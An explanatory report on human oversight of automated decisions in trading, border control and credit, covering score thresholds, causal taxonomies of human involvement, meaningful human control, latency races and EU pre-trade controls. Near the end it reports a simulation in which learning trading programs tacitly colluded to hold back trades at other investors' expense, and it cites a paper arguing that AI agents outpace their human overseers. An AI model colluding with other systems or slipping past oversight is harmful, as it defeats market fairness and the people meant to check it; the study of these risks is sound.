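# Using AI as decision support rather than final decision-maker: human oversight of automated decisions in trading, border control and credit

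## What separates advising from deciding

Human oversight of automated decisions means giving a person the knowledge, time and authority to change what a computer system does in a particular case. Trading firms use programs to send orders to stock exchanges, border agencies use gates that compare a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport, and lenders use scoring models to estimate whether a borrower will repay. A person is usually present too, but nobody can tell from the job title whether that person decides the outcome or only watches it happen.

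Three invented cases, with rough times, show the range.

Suppose a fund wants to buy 50,000 shares in a company by the end of the day. A trader enters the order and the highest price the fund will pay into an execution program, which splits the purchase into several hundred small orders and chooses the size and timing of each based on market conditions. The trader has minutes to decide what to buy and at what limit, but the program sends each small order within thousandths of a second of the price change that triggered it, which is too fast for a person to decide whether to send it.

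At an automated border gate, software compares a live image of the traveller with the one on her passport's chip. If the two are similar enough and the other checks come back clean, the gate opens within seconds. An officer watching a row of gates could stop her, but only if he noticed a problem in that time, so for most travellers the software makes the decision.

A man applies online for a loan of 8,000 euros. A model almost instantly scores him on his income, debts and payment history. The lender would have automatically approved a high score and refused a low one. His score falls in between, so the file goes to a loan officer, who might spend twenty minutes on it, or two if forty more are waiting. She formally makes the decision, though she may not in practice.

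The loan officer's software is meant as *decision support*, which informs or recommends while a person makes the decision and can readily depart from the recommendation. The instant refusal is a *solely automated decision*, one made about a person without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts such decisions, and courts and regulators have had to work out what "meaningful" requires. The small share orders don't count as solely automated decisions, however little anyone monitors them, because they are not decisions about a person.

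A system has a *human in the loop* if nothing takes effect until a person acts on the individual case, and a *human on the loop* if it acts by default while a person watches and can step in. A system can have a human in the loop without being decision support, as when the process requires a clerk's click but gives her no realistic way to refuse.

### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so the answer to whether a decision is automated may differ from stage to stage.

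In all three cases machines do nearly all the gathering and analysing, but they differ in how much of the choosing they do. The trader makes one choice for the whole purchase, and the program then makes hundreds more and acts on each. At the border the machine handles all four stages, from gathering to acting, for a traveller whose face matches. The lender's system chooses and acts for high and low scores but does not choose for those in between.

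Even there, the loan officer chooses at the third stage from material that the first two have shaped. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the steps a system goes through before it recommends anything determine which data matter and what to infer from them. If the model leaves out an applicant's new job that starts next month, the officer will learn of it only by looking beyond the score.

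### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A *score* is a number that a model assigns to a case. It doesn't determine the outcome until someone picks a *threshold*, the score at which the system switches from one outcome to another. Any threshold will produce two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a flag, such as a refusal in lending, on a case that should have passed, and a *false negative* is a pass for a case that should have been flagged.

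Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer borrowers. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity no case goes to a loan officer.

| Outcome | Refuse below 50 | Refuse below 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 810 | 873 |
| Would repay, refused (false positive) | 90 | 27 |
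| Would default, refused | 70 | 40 |
| Would default, approved (false negative) | 30 | 60 |

With the stricter threshold of 50, the model catches 70% of the defaulters and wrongly refuses 10% of the good borrowers. Because good borrowers outnumber bad ones nine to one, 90 of the 160 people it refuses, more than half, would have repaid.

Lowering the threshold to 40 cuts total errors from 120 to 87 but doubles the number of bad loans. Which threshold is better depends on what each error costs. If the profit lost by turning away a good borrower is 1 and the loss on a default is *c*, the strict threshold costs the lender 90 + 30*c* and the lenient one 27 + 60*c*. These are equal at *c* = 2.1, so a lender that loses more than 2.1 times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan will prefer the strict threshold. That threshold refuses 93 more people than the lenient one, and the 63 of them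 who would have repaid appear in the sum only as lost profit. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore making a decision about a thousand people without reading their files.

Suppose a *reviewer* examines each of the 160 refusals under the strict threshold before it goes out. She changes the outcomes in the table only through *overrides*, decisions that depart from the machine's recommendation. Suppose she overrides 55 refusals, and 45 of those people repay while 10 default, so she was right more than four times in five. The lender's cost is now 45 + 40*c*, which is lower than the unreviewed 90 + 30*c* only if *c* is below 4.5. If defaults cost more than that, a fairly good reviewer has made the lender worse off, though 45 people have a loan they deserved, so the value of the review depends on whether it is meant to protect the lender or the applicants.

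### Why the label can mislead

A firm can describe both of these reviewers, the one who signs everything and the one who overrides 55 times, as a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this habit to greenwashing because the phrase makes a product look good but leaves out what the person actually does. They attribute part of the confusion to two meanings of "loop". In robotics, a control loop runs from sensors to a controller and back to the motors, and a human operator in that circuit can steer. Between colleagues, "keep me in the loop" is a request for information, usually with no expectation of acting on it. A border officer who receives a log of every gate opening is in the loop only in the second sense and has no control over the gates.

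Wilson and colleagues want people to use the metaphor less freely. When they see it applied to a working decision system, they ask what effect the person has and whether there is any evidence of that effect. These are the right questions, and a lender could answer them from its records of overrides and later defaults, at least for the loans it made.

Calling a system's output "advice" can be just as misleading. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool, which came close to being the decision-maker. This is sometimes called "quasi-automation". The EDPS proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should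 treat the system as fully automated and oversee it accordingly.

In credit, the advice and the decision can come from different companies, one that computes the score and another that refuses the loan. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

The EDPS gives no figure for how often officers in the Durham example agreed with the tool, and a high figure would not prove much. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, a careful officer who reaches her own view every time will usually agree with it, and so will an officer with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Their decisions will differ only in the cases where the tool is wrong.

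### Gate or switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, also base their taxonomy of human involvement on what would have happened otherwise. They keep the familiar terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but define them causally. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision that takes effect without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, modify or override them. They call the first role a gate and the second a switch.

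The difference between advising and deciding is easy to miss on older scales that rank systems by how much authority the machine has. On one such scale, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and a computer at level 6 carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. If a loan officer is away when the computer suggests granting a loan, the application waits for her at level 5, but at level 6 the lender pays out once the veto period ends.

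Under these definitions, a mandatory sign-off is a gate even when the person gives it mechanically, so the reviewer who signs all 160 refusals is in the loop. The reviewer is necessary to every outcome, because none takes effect without the signature. A person on the loop watches a process that runs by default, and she is necessary only to the outcomes she changes. When she lets an output stand, she makes no causal difference to it, but she may still be doing her job, because she would have stopped a bad one.

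The answer also depends on which process is meant. For the purchase of 50,000 shares, the trader is a gate, since nothing happens until she enters the order. For each of the small orders she could at most be a switch, but she is far too slow for that, so she relies on the price limit she entered beforehand. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement, in which a person limits the permitted actions in advance, observes how the system behaves and revises the limits. They distinguish it from synchronous involvement, where a person can intervene before an output takes effect, and asynchronous involvement, where a person reviews logs afterwards and corrects future behaviour. Only synchronous involvement can change the individual decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a related label, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance,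 and warns that they see harm to individuals late.

The trader cannot stop order number 212, but she still has some control of the purchase because she can make sure that the fund never pays more than its limit. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control exists at several levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up.

A border officer can be both a switch and a gate within a minute. He is a switch for a traveller whose face matches, but a gate for the next one, whose face does not match, because that traveller cannot enter until he acts. A loan applicant who complains about an instant refusal is a harder case, since the refusal has already taken effect. The complaint is probably best read as opening a second process, in which the officer who handles it is the gate.

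Baum and Laux also argue that oversight in the proper sense is a way of being on the loop, because an overseer stands outside the process while a gatekeeper is part of it. A loan officer who must sign every file is part of the lending process, and she oversees it only insofar as she also steps back and asks whether the scores make sense. One person can do both, but having to keep files moving may deprive her of the distance she needs to check them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their taxonomy and agrees that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

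By contrast, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ranks in-the-loop control as the strongest form, and the slowest. It adds that such control degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A loan officer with twenty minutes per file probably protects applicants better than a supervisor with a dashboard, but this is much less clear if the officer has only two minutes.

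### Meaningful human control

Being in the right causal position is therefore not enough for control, and the causal taxonomy does not imply that it is. A common starting point for what else control requires is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wrote about autonomous weapons, where the phrase "meaningful human control" comes from, but intended their account to apply more widely. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person may be able to influence only the less important parts of the process, or may have too little information or too few options. Their example is someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. They set out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

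The condition they call *tracking* requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A credit model can fail in the same way. If it relies on something that merely happened to accompany default in past data, its results may look good for years, but it will still refuse an applicant who has that feature and would have repaid.

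The other condition, *tracing*, is that one can follow an outcome back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who properly understood it. The idea comes from ordinary moral responsibility. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when he crashes, but we hold him responsible because he was capable when he chose to drink. Similarly, nobody needs to control a share order at the millisecond it is sent, provided that someone understood the program and its limits when they switched it on.

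The account leaves open whose reasons the system should track. They may be those of designers or legislators as well as the person at the desk, and a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends. A lender's model that responds faultlessly to the lender's reasons might meet the tracking condition while ignoring everything an applicant would think relevant. People who disagree about whose reasons count will disagree about whether the model meets the condition. The tracing condition is less open to dispute. A trading desk fails it if nobody there or at the supplier can explain the behaviour of a bought-in program the desk runs, even if a trader watches the screen all day.

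## Why speed and volume push decisions to machines

Four pressures move decisions from people to machines: speed, the number of cases, the amount of information in each case, and competition from rivals who have already automated. A trader may understand her execution program perfectly, for example, and still be too slow to approve its orders one by one. These pressures have different remedies. Hiring more people helps with the number of cases but doesn't shorten reaction time.

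### Reaction time

Suppose a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, is offering shares in London at 100 pence when share-index futures jump in Chicago. Because the offer is now too cheap, other firms send orders to buy, and the market maker tries to cancel it. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so who wins depends on a few millionths of a second. Traders call buying at the outdated price *latency arbitrage*, or sniping.

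Ordinary market data show only the winners of these races because they don't record failed orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, therefore used the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, which includes failures. Their data cover about 2.2 billion messages for roughly the 350 largest UK stocks over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when two or more participants sent messages for the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market, within at most 500 microseconds (millionths of a second), and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

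The average stock in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, compared with about four expected by chance. The winner beat the first loser by a mean of 79 microseconds and a median of 46, and the most common gap was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays in the exchange's equipment. Races made up 22% of FTSE 100 trading volume.

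For comparison, *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly 1,469 adults pressed a button when a shape appeared on a screen, a task that requires no judgement. They took 213 milliseconds on average after correction for equipment delays, about 2,700 times the average gap in a race. A day's races in one stock lasted 43 milliseconds in total, a fifth of the time people took to press the button.

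The trading figures are more than ten years old, but current systems are no easier for people to keep up with. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) measured a working system that takes about one microsecond to update its record of the orders on offer. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) reports that fast systems decide in a few microseconds.

Races accounted for 22% of trading volume, and for less than half even when Aquilina and colleagues widened the window to three milliseconds. A fund that wants to buy 50,000 shares by the end of the day is not racing anyone, but it is exposed to faster traders whenever it leaves an order standing in the market. In races, the six fastest firms did about 80% of the buying and selling against standing orders, while firms outside that group had placed 58% of the standing orders that were hit. Slower traders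 therefore need machines partly to protect themselves from faster traders' machines.

### Number of cases

Loan applications don't go stale in a millisecond, but a lender may receive a great many of them. The number of reviewers it needs follows from a simple formula:

reviewers needed = (cases per day × share referred × minutes per case) ÷ working minutes per reviewer

A hypothetical lender receives 20,000 applications a day. A proper review takes 12 minutes and a reviewer has 360 working minutes a day, so reviewing every application would take about 667 reviewers. If the lender refers only 15% of applications to people, it needs 100 reviewers for those 3,000 files.

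If the lender employs 56 people and has them review every file, they have 20,160 minutes between them, or about one minute per application. At 12 minutes each, they could review 1,680 files, or 8.4% of the total. The lender can truthfully advertise the one-minute checks as human review of every application, but far more applicants would get a review that might change the decision if staff spent 12 minutes on each of fewer files.

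Daily averages also hide peaks, which matter most at borders. If a flight lands with 300 passengers and an officer needs 45 seconds for each, five officers clear the hall in 45 minutes. If three such flights land together, the last passenger waits two and a quarter hours. An agency with enough officers for the day's total can still have far too few for each morning's peak.

In trading, too, hiring enough reviewers is a separate problem from reviewing orders fast enough. The London data averaged about 150,000 messages per stock per day. Each action by a trader generates at least two messages, so that is at most 75,000 actions. Reviewing each action for ten seconds would take about 35 people per stock. A large exchange could conceivably hire that many, but their reviews would be useless because they would delay every order by ten seconds.

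### Information per case

The 12 minutes in the formula depend on how much the officer has to read. Suppose the lender starts collecting two years of bank records, and a typical applicant has 1,500 transactions. At two seconds each, reading them adds 50 minutes to each review, and the staff needed to review 15% of applications rises from 100 to about 517. No lender will hire that many, so the officer will instead read a summary whose contents were chosen by software.

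The OECD's *AI in finance* (2021) describes machine learning as attractive to financial firms partly because it finds relationships in data that people could not find and lets asset managers monitor thousands of risk measures a day. In an extreme case, Maciejewski's data for a single futures contract contain several billion packets from little more than a year, so a trader watching that contract on a screen can see only what somebody has chosen to show from the data.

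AI agents are programs that carry out many steps without instructions for each. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce these steps faster than their overseers can meaningfully review them, and that users who must keep approving them stop paying close attention. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers rather than lenders or traders. But a loan officer whose files an agent had assembled would face the same difficulty, since she would have to check the agent's steps as well as the applicant's papers.

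### Competition

A firm that would prefer to go slower may feel it has to keep up with its rivals. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) likens the race for speed to a prisoner's dilemma. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two firms compete for a prize of 10, and faster equipment costs 4. If neither buys it, they split the prize and get 5 each. If only one buys it, that firm wins the whole prize and nets 6, while the other gets nothing. If both buy it, they split the prize and net 1 each. Each firm does better by buying, whatever its rival does, so both buy and end up with 1 instead of 5.

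Cryptocurrency markets may have gone through something similar. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracks a form of arbitrage made up of two trades in quick succession. On the exchange Binance, the most common gap between the trades was at first 70 to 80 milliseconds and later fell to between 0 and 10. The paper suggests growing competition as the cause, which fits the falling profit per sequence, though the timings alone can't prove it. Even the longer gap was too short for a human trader, so machines were competing with each other from the start.

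Lenders also compete on speed, though less intensely than trading firms. If one lender answers in a minute and another takes two days, some borrowers will accept the first offer they get. Automation is also cheaper. The OECD cites a 2018 forecast that AI could cut the financial industry's operating costs by 22% by 2030, though this reflects the industry's hopes rather than measured savings. A border agency has no competitors, so the pressure on it to decide quickly must come from queues, budgets and airlines.

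### The argument from necessity

Put together, these pressures seem to support a short argument:

1. Some decisions come too fast, or in too great a number, for people to make them.
2. If people cannot make a decision, a machine must.
3. Therefore machines must make these decisions.

"Cannot" can mean several things. Nobody can react in 79 microseconds, however much a firm pays, but the lender with 20,000 applications can hire 667 reviewers. If each reviewer costs 300 euros and handles 30 files a day, a review costs 10 euros. That is 0.125% of an 8,000-euro loan, or 0.25% if the lender turns down half its applicants and has to recover the cost from the rest. On a 200-euro loan it is 5% or 10%, which could easily exceed the profit. Reviewing every file is therefore affordable for large loans and probably unaffordable for very small ones. Referring only 15% of files to reviewers saves the lender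 about 170,000 euros a day, which is a good reason to automate, but the lender should present it as a way to save money rather than claim that full review is impossible.

A machine also doesn't have to make every decision that people cannot. A firm can decline the activity altogether, set limits beforehand, as the trader does with her maximum price, or send some of the cases to people. At most, speed and volume prevent people from approving every case at the current pace, which somebody chose.

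### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed in trading on the market design exchanges chose, which treats time as continuous and processes orders one after another. They propose *frequent batch auctions* instead, in which it doesn't matter whose order arrives first within a short interval. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then works out the single price at which supply meets demand and carries out all the matching trades at that price.

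In the earlier example, where a share offered at 100 pence is suddenly worth 101, the fastest buyer in continuous trading pays 100 and keeps the difference. In a batch auction, several buyers' orders arrive in the same interval, and each would rather pay nearly 101 than miss out, so they bid the price up and the seller keeps most of the gain. The seller also has until the end of the interval to cancel. A firm that is 79 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only when the news arrives in the last 79 microseconds of the interval, which happens less than one time in a thousand.

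Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading against standing orders by 17%. They calculated this from theory and the 2015 data, and trials are scarce. The best available evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which made the opposite change. Until March 2020 it matched orders in auctions roughly every five seconds, according to The TRADE, and then it switched to continuous trading.

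In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) found that adverse selection, the loss people suffer when faster or better-informed traders trade against their standing orders, rose substantially after the switch to continuous trading. A fall in other trading costs offset part of the increase. In an earlier version, Indriawan and colleagues had concluded more firmly that trading costs rose overall and that fewer shares were on offer, so the finding on adverse selection seems more reliable than any conclusion about total cost.

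Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) presents the same switch as a success, citing narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, more liquidity and steadier prices. Citadel Securities is a leading high-frequency trader, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The switch also happened in the month of the pandemic crash, so any before-and-after comparison depends heavily on how researchers adjust for the crash. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that the exchange had wanted more efficient trading and better information for traders before they trade. Whoever is right about the costs, stock trading does not need microsecond speeds, since a national stock market matched orders every five seconds until 2020.

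Few exchanges have adopted batch auctions. *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* concedes that they "have not caught on" despite their advantages, and calls for market experiments to find out why.

A *speed bump* is a smaller change. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. Meanwhile, its software monitors prices elsewhere and updates traders' quotes, often before the sniping order arrives. When the US securities regulator, the SEC, approved the same approach for a new options exchange in 2025, Citadel Securities sued. Its lawyer told the court that the rule favoured one group of sophisticated traders, Bloomberg Law (2026) reported, and the firm denied that latency arbitrage was a real problem. The Eleventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the approval in May 2026. According to a commentary in the Yale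 Journal on Regulation, the court deferred to the SEC both on whether there was a problem and on whether the remedy would work, so the ruling allows IEX to try the speed bump but isn't evidence that it works.

Neither reform would let a person decide individual orders. A tenth of a second is less than half a human reaction time, and 350 microseconds is about a six-hundredth of one. Even Taiwan's five seconds would give a trader little time to think before clicking. But a slower clock reduces the penalty for delay. In a race, a firm that adds a 50-microsecond safety check to its program may lose to one that skips it. In an auction held every tenth of a second, the same check should put the firm at almost no disadvantage.

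### Deadlines at the border and in lending

An officer at a passport desk has to admit a traveller, refuse her or ask her to wait within minutes, because she is standing in front of him. At a busy gate he has only a few seconds, but that limit comes from the queue rather than the task itself, and the length of the queue depends on how many desks the agency opens and how many flights land together. If he has doubts, he can take ten more minutes, though this delays the traveller and might make her miss a connecting flight. When someone applies for a visa weeks before a trip, hardly anything in the task requires an answer within the hour.

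Lending decisions also vary in how quickly they must be made. A credit-card payment at a till needs an answer in seconds because the shopper is waiting, and few people would use a card that took 12 minutes to approve a payment. A mortgage usually involves weeks of valuation and legal work, so an hour with a loan officer makes little difference. The online loan of 8,000 euros falls in between. A borrower whose car has broken down may badly want the money that day, and a rival lender may offer it.

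But that is a reason to speed up approvals, since lenders don't compete to refuse people faster. The applicant loses little by waiting a day for a refusal if someone reads his file in that time. If the hypothetical lender refuses 30% of its 20,000 applicants, it could approve the rest instantly and have a person spend 12 minutes on each refusal before it goes out. It would need 200 reviewers to do this.

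## How trading programs decide on orders, and the limits people set in advance

Trading programs send orders within thousandths of a second, so people can't review each one before it goes out, as a lender's staff can with refusals. Instead, people at the firm set limits beforehand on what a program may do, and other software checks each order against those limits. The fund's purchase of 50,000 shares shows when people make these decisions.

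### One order from start to finish

The trader enters the name of the share, the quantity, the deadline and the highest price she will pay, say 101 pence. She also picks a strategy. A common one aims to get close to the *volume-weighted average price*, the average price of the day's trades with larger trades counting for more. To do this, the program buys in proportion to forecast trading volume. If the fund wants 50,000 shares and the program forecasts that a million will be traded today, it aims to buy 5% of the forecast volume in each period. For a ten-minute period with a forecast of 40,000 shares, it plans to buy 2,000, perhaps in ten orders of 200.

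The exact moment and price of each order depend on *market data*, the exchange's stream of messages about trades and waiting orders. The program uses these messages to calculate a *signal*, such as a forecast that the price will rise in the next few seconds. Suppose sellers are asking 100 pence and buyers are offering 99.9. The program can offer 99.9 and wait for a seller, or pay 100 and get the shares at once. Waiting saves a tenth of a penny per share, but the price may rise in the meantime. The program pays 100 if the signal forecasts a rise, or if it has bought only 27,000 shares when it should have bought 30,000 by then under its schedule.

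Before an order leaves the firm, software compares its price and size with preset limits. The exchange runs its own checks, then matches the order with a waiting seller or adds it to the queue. After a trade, the firm's systems add the shares to the fund's position and look for anything unusual.

People watch this last stage. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have both the trader in charge and a risk team independent of that trader monitor trading in real time, with software that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem. A faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second could send 5,000 before the alert. Whoever sees it can use a kill switch to cancel outstanding orders and stop new ones, but only checks made before orders reach the exchange can prevent the first bad trades.

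Some funds automate the trader's choices too. RTS 6 distinguishes *investment decision algorithms*, which choose what to buy or sell, from *order execution algorithms*, which determine how to carry out the trade. If a fund uses both, the last person to exercise judgement about a purchase may be whoever approved the programs months earlier.

### Where EU law draws the line

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The wording about human intervention seems to let a firm claim that the rules don't apply if a trader approves every order.

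In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, treats trading as algorithmic when an algorithm determines an order's parameters, even if a trader approves the order. If a program proposes 2,000 shares at 99.9 pence and waits for the trader's click, this is algorithmic trading, even if she rejects half the proposals. It isn't algorithmic trading if the program only flags a share as cheap and she works out and places the order by hand. The definition also covers programs that split a large order into small ones, but not those that only choose which exchange to send an order to.

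A trader who clicks to approve an order is a human in the loop, and if she can readily refuse, the program may count as decision support. This involvement matters under the GDPR but makes no difference in trading law, because the two laws address different harms. ESMA sees the danger of algorithmic trading in the parameters themselves, and an order for ten times too many shares disturbs the market just as much if a person approved it.

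Programs that only provide information are exempt only if the execution isn't algorithmic. A model that ranks shares is exempt when a trader acts on the ranking by hand, but not when the ranking feeds an execution program. ESMA notes that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. Its briefing isn't binding, as ESMA (2026) said when announcing it, but it sets out what national regulators should look for. The law firm Macfarlanes warns clients in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that even order processing that seems basic could fall under the rules.

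### Limits on each order

RTS 6 lists the checks that an order must pass before it reaches the exchange. The limits in the right-hand column are invented.

| Control | What it stops | Possible limit for this purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders outside a set price range | 3% either side of the last trade |
| Maximum order value | Orders worth too much money | £100,000 |
| Maximum order volume | Orders for too many shares | 100,000 shares |
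| Message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | 50 messages a second |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that keeps repeating | 1,000 repetitions |

Once a strategy reaches the throttle's limit, the system switches itself off and stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

Size limits can fail when a program splits a large order into smaller ones. Suppose a fault stops the execution program from recording what it has already bought, so it keeps buying. Each order for 200 shares is far below every size limit, but after 1,000 of them the fund owns 200,000 shares. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to both the original instruction (the *parent order*) and the small *child orders*, and to compare the running total of the child orders with the parent. If the parent order were for 50,000 shares, that comparison would stop the faulty program after 250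 child orders.

People also have to choose the numbers for these limits, much as lenders set a threshold for loans. A 3% collar may block sensible orders on a day when prices swing by 5%, while a 20% collar would let most pricing mistakes through. ESMA expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set the limits together and count how often each one is triggered.

### Hard and soft blocks

Suppose a trader means to type 50,000 and types 500,000. A *soft block* warns her but lets her go ahead, while a *hard block* stops the order. ESMA reads RTS 6 as requiring firms to have hard blocks, and it strongly recommends soft blocks set at lower levels so that the warning comes first. It also recommends that overriding a soft block take some work, such as entering the quantity again. Retyping the number gives the trader a decent chance of noticing the extra zero, which she could easily miss if she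 only had to click "OK".

Firms don't always use the terms this way. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if the trader or her desk can lift it, whatever the firm calls it. The trader also may not get round a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. RTS 6 allows a firm to release a blocked order in exceptional circumstances if the risk team verifies it and a designated person authorises it, so the trader can't override the block alone.

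When a fund reaches the exchange through its broker's systems, the broker must run its own checks, separate from the fund's, and only the broker may change the limits in those checks. The exchange must also apply price collars and size limits, under a companion rule that appears in the UK as the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*. The mistaken order for 500,000 shares could therefore be checked against three sets of limits, each controlled by a different organisation.

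US law also relies on brokers to limit risk. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one, and requires them to keep controls that systematically limit the broker's financial exposure. According to *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, a firm must test these controls periodically and its chief executive must certify them every year. People who design or significantly modify trading algorithms must also register.

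### Testing, launch and named owners

Much of the human work happens before a program sends its first real order. Under RTS 6, a firm must test the program in an environment cut off from live trading and check that it communicates properly with the exchange. Before launch, the firm also caps the number of different instruments and exchanges the program may use, the size of its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders. A person designated by senior management then authorises the launch. The firm records who made and who approved each later change. At least once a year, it must also show that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

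These records let an investigator trace a bad order to a named person, which partly meets the tracing condition for meaningful human control. But a signature doesn't prove that the person understood the program.

The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls (*Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). Many kept detailed inventories showing who owned each algorithm and who was allowed to run it. Firms launched programs in stages, beginning with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

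The weaknesses the FCA found had more to do with people. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge how they traded, and some barely understood the controls. Some firms that had bought algorithms from outside suppliers poorly understood how they were developed. In some cases, a few staff had to investigate many alerts about possible market abuse. The FCA doesn't give figures, but if two people each worked six hours a day on 300 daily alerts, they would have less than two and a half minutes per alert.

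The review drew on the firms' own self-assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. These sources are good evidence that the controls exist, but weaker evidence of how they would perform when something goes wrong.

### Programs that keep learning

Approval before launch works best for a program that stays the same, because one that learns from new data may behave differently a month later. ESMA gives retraining a machine-learning component as an example of a *material change*, one that may alter how an algorithm behaves or how risky it is. Such a change requires new testing, and the firm must approve and record it.

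Small adjustments are harder to control. Suppose a program recalibrates itself every Friday and each time increases its typical order by 2%. No single increase seems large enough to test, but after a year the program's orders are 2.8 times as large. ESMA tells firms to manage this risk but doesn't say how much drift is too much. A firm would probably catch the drift if it compared the program with the last version it tested, not just with the previous week's.

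ESMA reports that some firms already use neural networks or generative AI to produce signals, which conventional programs turn into orders, often without human intervention. The EU AI Act doesn't currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, so most of the relevant rules come from RTS 6. Its order limits suit this arrangement fairly well, since a price collar can stop a badly priced order even if nobody knows why the model produced the signal behind it.

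### Collusion without an agreement

Limits of this kind can't stop orders that are harmless individually but harmful together. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which competing programs learned to hold back their trading and so earn more at everyone else's expense.

An example with invented numbers, based on their model, illustrates the incentive. Two programs have information that a share is worth 12 pence more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by a penny, and both pay the final price. If each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by 8 pence and each makes 4 pence a share, or £160. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by 6 pence and each makes £180. But if one buys 3,000, the other can make £202.50 by buying 4,500, which leaves the first with £135. Competing programs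 would therefore be expected to buy 4,000 each.

The simulated programs used *Q-learning*, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table with a score for every possible order in every situation, and after each round it updates the score of the order it has just placed:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest result (0.01 in the main simulations), and ρ is the weight on future profits (set at 0.95). The programs choose mostly at random at first and later pick the order with the highest score. They can't communicate, and nobody has told them to cooperate.

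The programs learned restraint anyway, and Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happened. When there is little random trading by others, the last price shows whether every program held back. The programs traded cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one, so a program that bought too much set off a period of competition that cut its own profits as well. In one such market, profits were about 10% above the competitive level, and that gain was roughly three-quarters of what a perfect cartel would have achieved.

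When a lot of random trading made prices noisy, the programs became cautious by mistake. If a large order happened to lose money, it got a very low score, so the program stopped trying it and the score was never corrected. If a large order happened to make money, the program repeated it until the score fell to a realistic level. Over time, the programs stopped placing large orders.

Size limits would not detect either pattern, because the colluding programs place smaller orders than they would if they were competing. Investigators looking for messages between conspirators would find none. Other investors are worse off because the market becomes less liquid and prices reflect the value of shares less accurately.

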